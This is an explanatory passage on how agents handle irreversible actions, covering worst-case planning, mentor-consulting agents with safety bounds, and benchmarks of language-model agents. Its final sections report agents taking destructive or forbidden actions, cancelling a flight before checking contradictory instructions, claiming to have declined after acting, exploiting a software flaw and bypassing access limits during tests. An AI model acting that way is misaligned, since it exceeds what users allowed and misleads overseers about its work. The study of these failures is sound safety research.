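A worst-case agent can also abandon its plan even though it has learned nothing new. Suppose the farm agent can permanently drain a marsh, which is worth 10 if the designers want crops and −2 if they want flowers. Afterwards it can either dig a pond, worth 0 if they want crops and 10 if they want flowers, or build a road, worth 5 in either case.

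| Plan | Designers want crops | Designers want flowers | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drain the marsh, then dig the pond | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Drain the marsh, then build the road | 15 | 3 | 3 |
| Build the road only | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Dig the pond only | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The agent chooses the first plan because the pond makes up for the marsh if the designers want flowers. After draining the marsh, it looks ahead and compares a pond, which has a worst case of 0, with a road, which has a worst case of 5, so it builds the road. It ends up with a worst case of 3, but could have had 5 by leaving the marsh alone.

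An agent that averages over the hypotheses does not have this problem, because the marsh adds the same amount to the average of both plans. A worst-case agent compares rewards across hypotheses, and the marsh adds a different amount under each one, so forgetting it has the same effect as shifting the zero points of their reward scales. The agent can stay consistent by still counting past rewards under every hypothesis, or by committing to its original plan. Either would work on the farm, but both make planning harder.

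### Consulting a mentor

Paralysis is less of a problem if the agent can hand a decision to somebody else. Cohen and Hutter's agent considers many models of the world, each of which predicts what the agent will observe and how much reward it will receive. If its pessimism β is 0.95, it selects models, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds 95%, and then maximises its reward in the worst of them. With only the two farm hypotheses, it would refuse to clear if the flower hypothesis had a probability of 5% or more. If it split the crop hypothesis into many less likely versions, the flower hypothesis would rank higher, and the agent might refuse even if that hypothesis had a probability below 5%.

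Before each action, the agent may let a mentor choose. It estimates what the mentor could achieve by drawing a world and a model of the mentor at random from its beliefs. The agent defers to the mentor if this estimate exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if every action has a worst-case value of zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, while the probability of consulting the mentor falls to zero. Their safety guarantee is about events that have never happened before. Take any event E that a computer could recognise within certain limits of time and memory. The probability that the agent, rather than the mentor, ever causes E for the first time is at most

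(1 − β) / w

Here w is the probability the agent initially assigns to a world identical to the real one except that all reward stops once E happens. If w is one in a thousand and the agent ignores only one part in 100,000 of its belief, the upper bound is 1%.

The proof works because the real world and the doomed one produce the same observations until E happens, so no evidence can make the agent favour one over the other. As long as the agent considers the doomed world possible, causing E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent will do something else or ask the mentor. Its designers don't have to describe E or even think of it. This is an advantage over the off-switch game, where the agent would have no reason to ask if its designers forgot the flowers twice.

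The guarantee applies to welcome surprises as well as disasters, and it covers only the first occurrence of an event. Once the mentor has cleared one meadow, the agent has a precedent for clearing meadows, and the guarantee for that event no longer protects the others. The agent also requires far too much computation except with very simple models of the world, and the proof sets no limit on how long the agent may take to match the mentor.

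*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) derives rates for a different agent. It starts from a problem called Heaven or Hell, in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent that knows nothing else can't guarantee a good result, and worst-case reasoning doesn't help because both actions have the same worst case. A mentor who knows which action leads to high reward can show the agent.

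Their agent asks for help whenever its situation is too far from those where it has already received relevant advice. It also asks at random now and then, to improve its general predictions of what the mentor would do. The proof assumes that advice carries over to similar situations: following advice from a situation at distance x changes the results by at most L × x. The agent's regret is the mentor's expected total reward minus its own, when each starts from the same place. After T steps, regret and the number of requests for help grow no faster than

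regret: L × T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) × (d log T + 1/σ)

requests: T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) × (d + 1/σ + Dⁿ)

The number of dimensions needed to describe a situation is n, and d measures the variety of policies the mentor might have. A small σ means situations can be concentrated in a few places, which makes learning harder. Dⁿ is the average of the nth power of the greatest distance between any two situations the agent meets.

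The exponent is close to 1 when n is large because covering a space with many dimensions takes many requests. An earlier bound by Ortner and Ryabko, which assumes that every error is recoverable, has the same exponent. Plaut and colleagues first show that the agent's total added risk of making an irreparable error, compared with the mentor's, shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)), apart from the other factors. One such error can lose the reward of every remaining step, so they multiply this risk by T to get the main term of the regret bound. Since the exponent is below 1, regret per step and requests per step both fall towards zero as T grows, though possibly very slowly.

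| Dimensions | Exponent | Growth term after a million steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | About 32,000 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 0.95 | About 534,000 |

Real situations have far more than ten dimensions, and Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use. The algorithm also requires the agent to measure perfectly how unfamiliar a situation is. But the agent never observes its reward, so a faulty reward signal cannot mislead it. It depends on the mentor instead, so it will learn to clear meadows if the mentor clears them.

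### Whether language-model agents stop before irreversible steps

Language models that use software tools do not follow any of these algorithms, but they often have to decide whether to take a step they cannot undo. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models current in the first half of 2026 on 263 pairs of tasks. In one task of each pair, the agent should go ahead. The other task contained a single problem, such as missing information, conflicting evidence or a broken tool, and the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. An agent passed only if it got both tasks right, so one that always refused would score zero.

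The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and the average was 45.7%. The models completed 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed, but stopped correctly on only 59.1% of those where they should have stopped. They were no more careful when more was at stake, stopping correctly on 58.5% of tasks that would have changed something, such as sending an email, and on 61.8% of tasks that only asked for a report. Not every change is irreversible, so this is an imperfect measure of caution about irreversible actions. But an agent that followed a worst-case rule should have stopped correctly more often on the tasks that would have changed something.

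In 74% of the failures on tasks where the problem appeared only during the work, the agent had already seen the warning sign and carried on. On one task, seven models cancelled a flight before they noticed that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the cases where an agent should have stopped, it took the critical action or produced the result and then told the user that it had declined.

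Later models have related difficulties. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether agents notice that reading something can itself remove an option. In its 60 test worlds, an agent can read records and then travel back in time once, but it can't change anything it has read about. This violates the assumption in Good's theorem that getting information leaves the options unchanged. DeepSeek Flash rarely read the record that would remove the option it needed. Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5 played perfectly when reading was harmless, but they and GPT-4o-mini read the harmful record in between a quarter and three quarters of episodes. One sentence of warning in the rules prevented a third to a half of the three newer models' mistakes, and repeating it on every record prevented most of them. GPT-4o-mini did not improve. The newer models could apparently work out what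 they would lose, but did so reliably only when reminded at each step.

Some researchers write the caution into an agent's instructions. One set of instructions in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) tells the agent to quit if it cannot rule out harm from any of its possible next actions, but to prefer a safe alternative or a safe way to learn more if it has one. This is close to the worst-case rule, with quitting as the safe option, and it shares that rule's weakness when a half-finished job does harm. The instructions in *SteerBench-Work* (2026) are narrower. They tell a model to consult a person only if a step is materially risky, for example because it is destructive, costly or hard to reverse outside the agent's own workspace, and not just because the step is a commitment.

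There are also signs of improvement. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of test results from Claude's developer, Anthropic, reports that the company's Mythos Preview model behaved destructively in 18% to 25% of one set of coding tests, compared with 40% to 48% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. These tests supplied the beginning of the model's response, so the rates do not measure how often either model is destructive in ordinary use.

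Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases outside simulated environments. During tests and internal work, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and got around limits on data access. In most cases, it could not finish the task as given and worked around the restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the real-world effects minimal, but *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about what Claude was allowed to do might have prevented some of the failures, though it expects unclear tasks to come up every day in real use.
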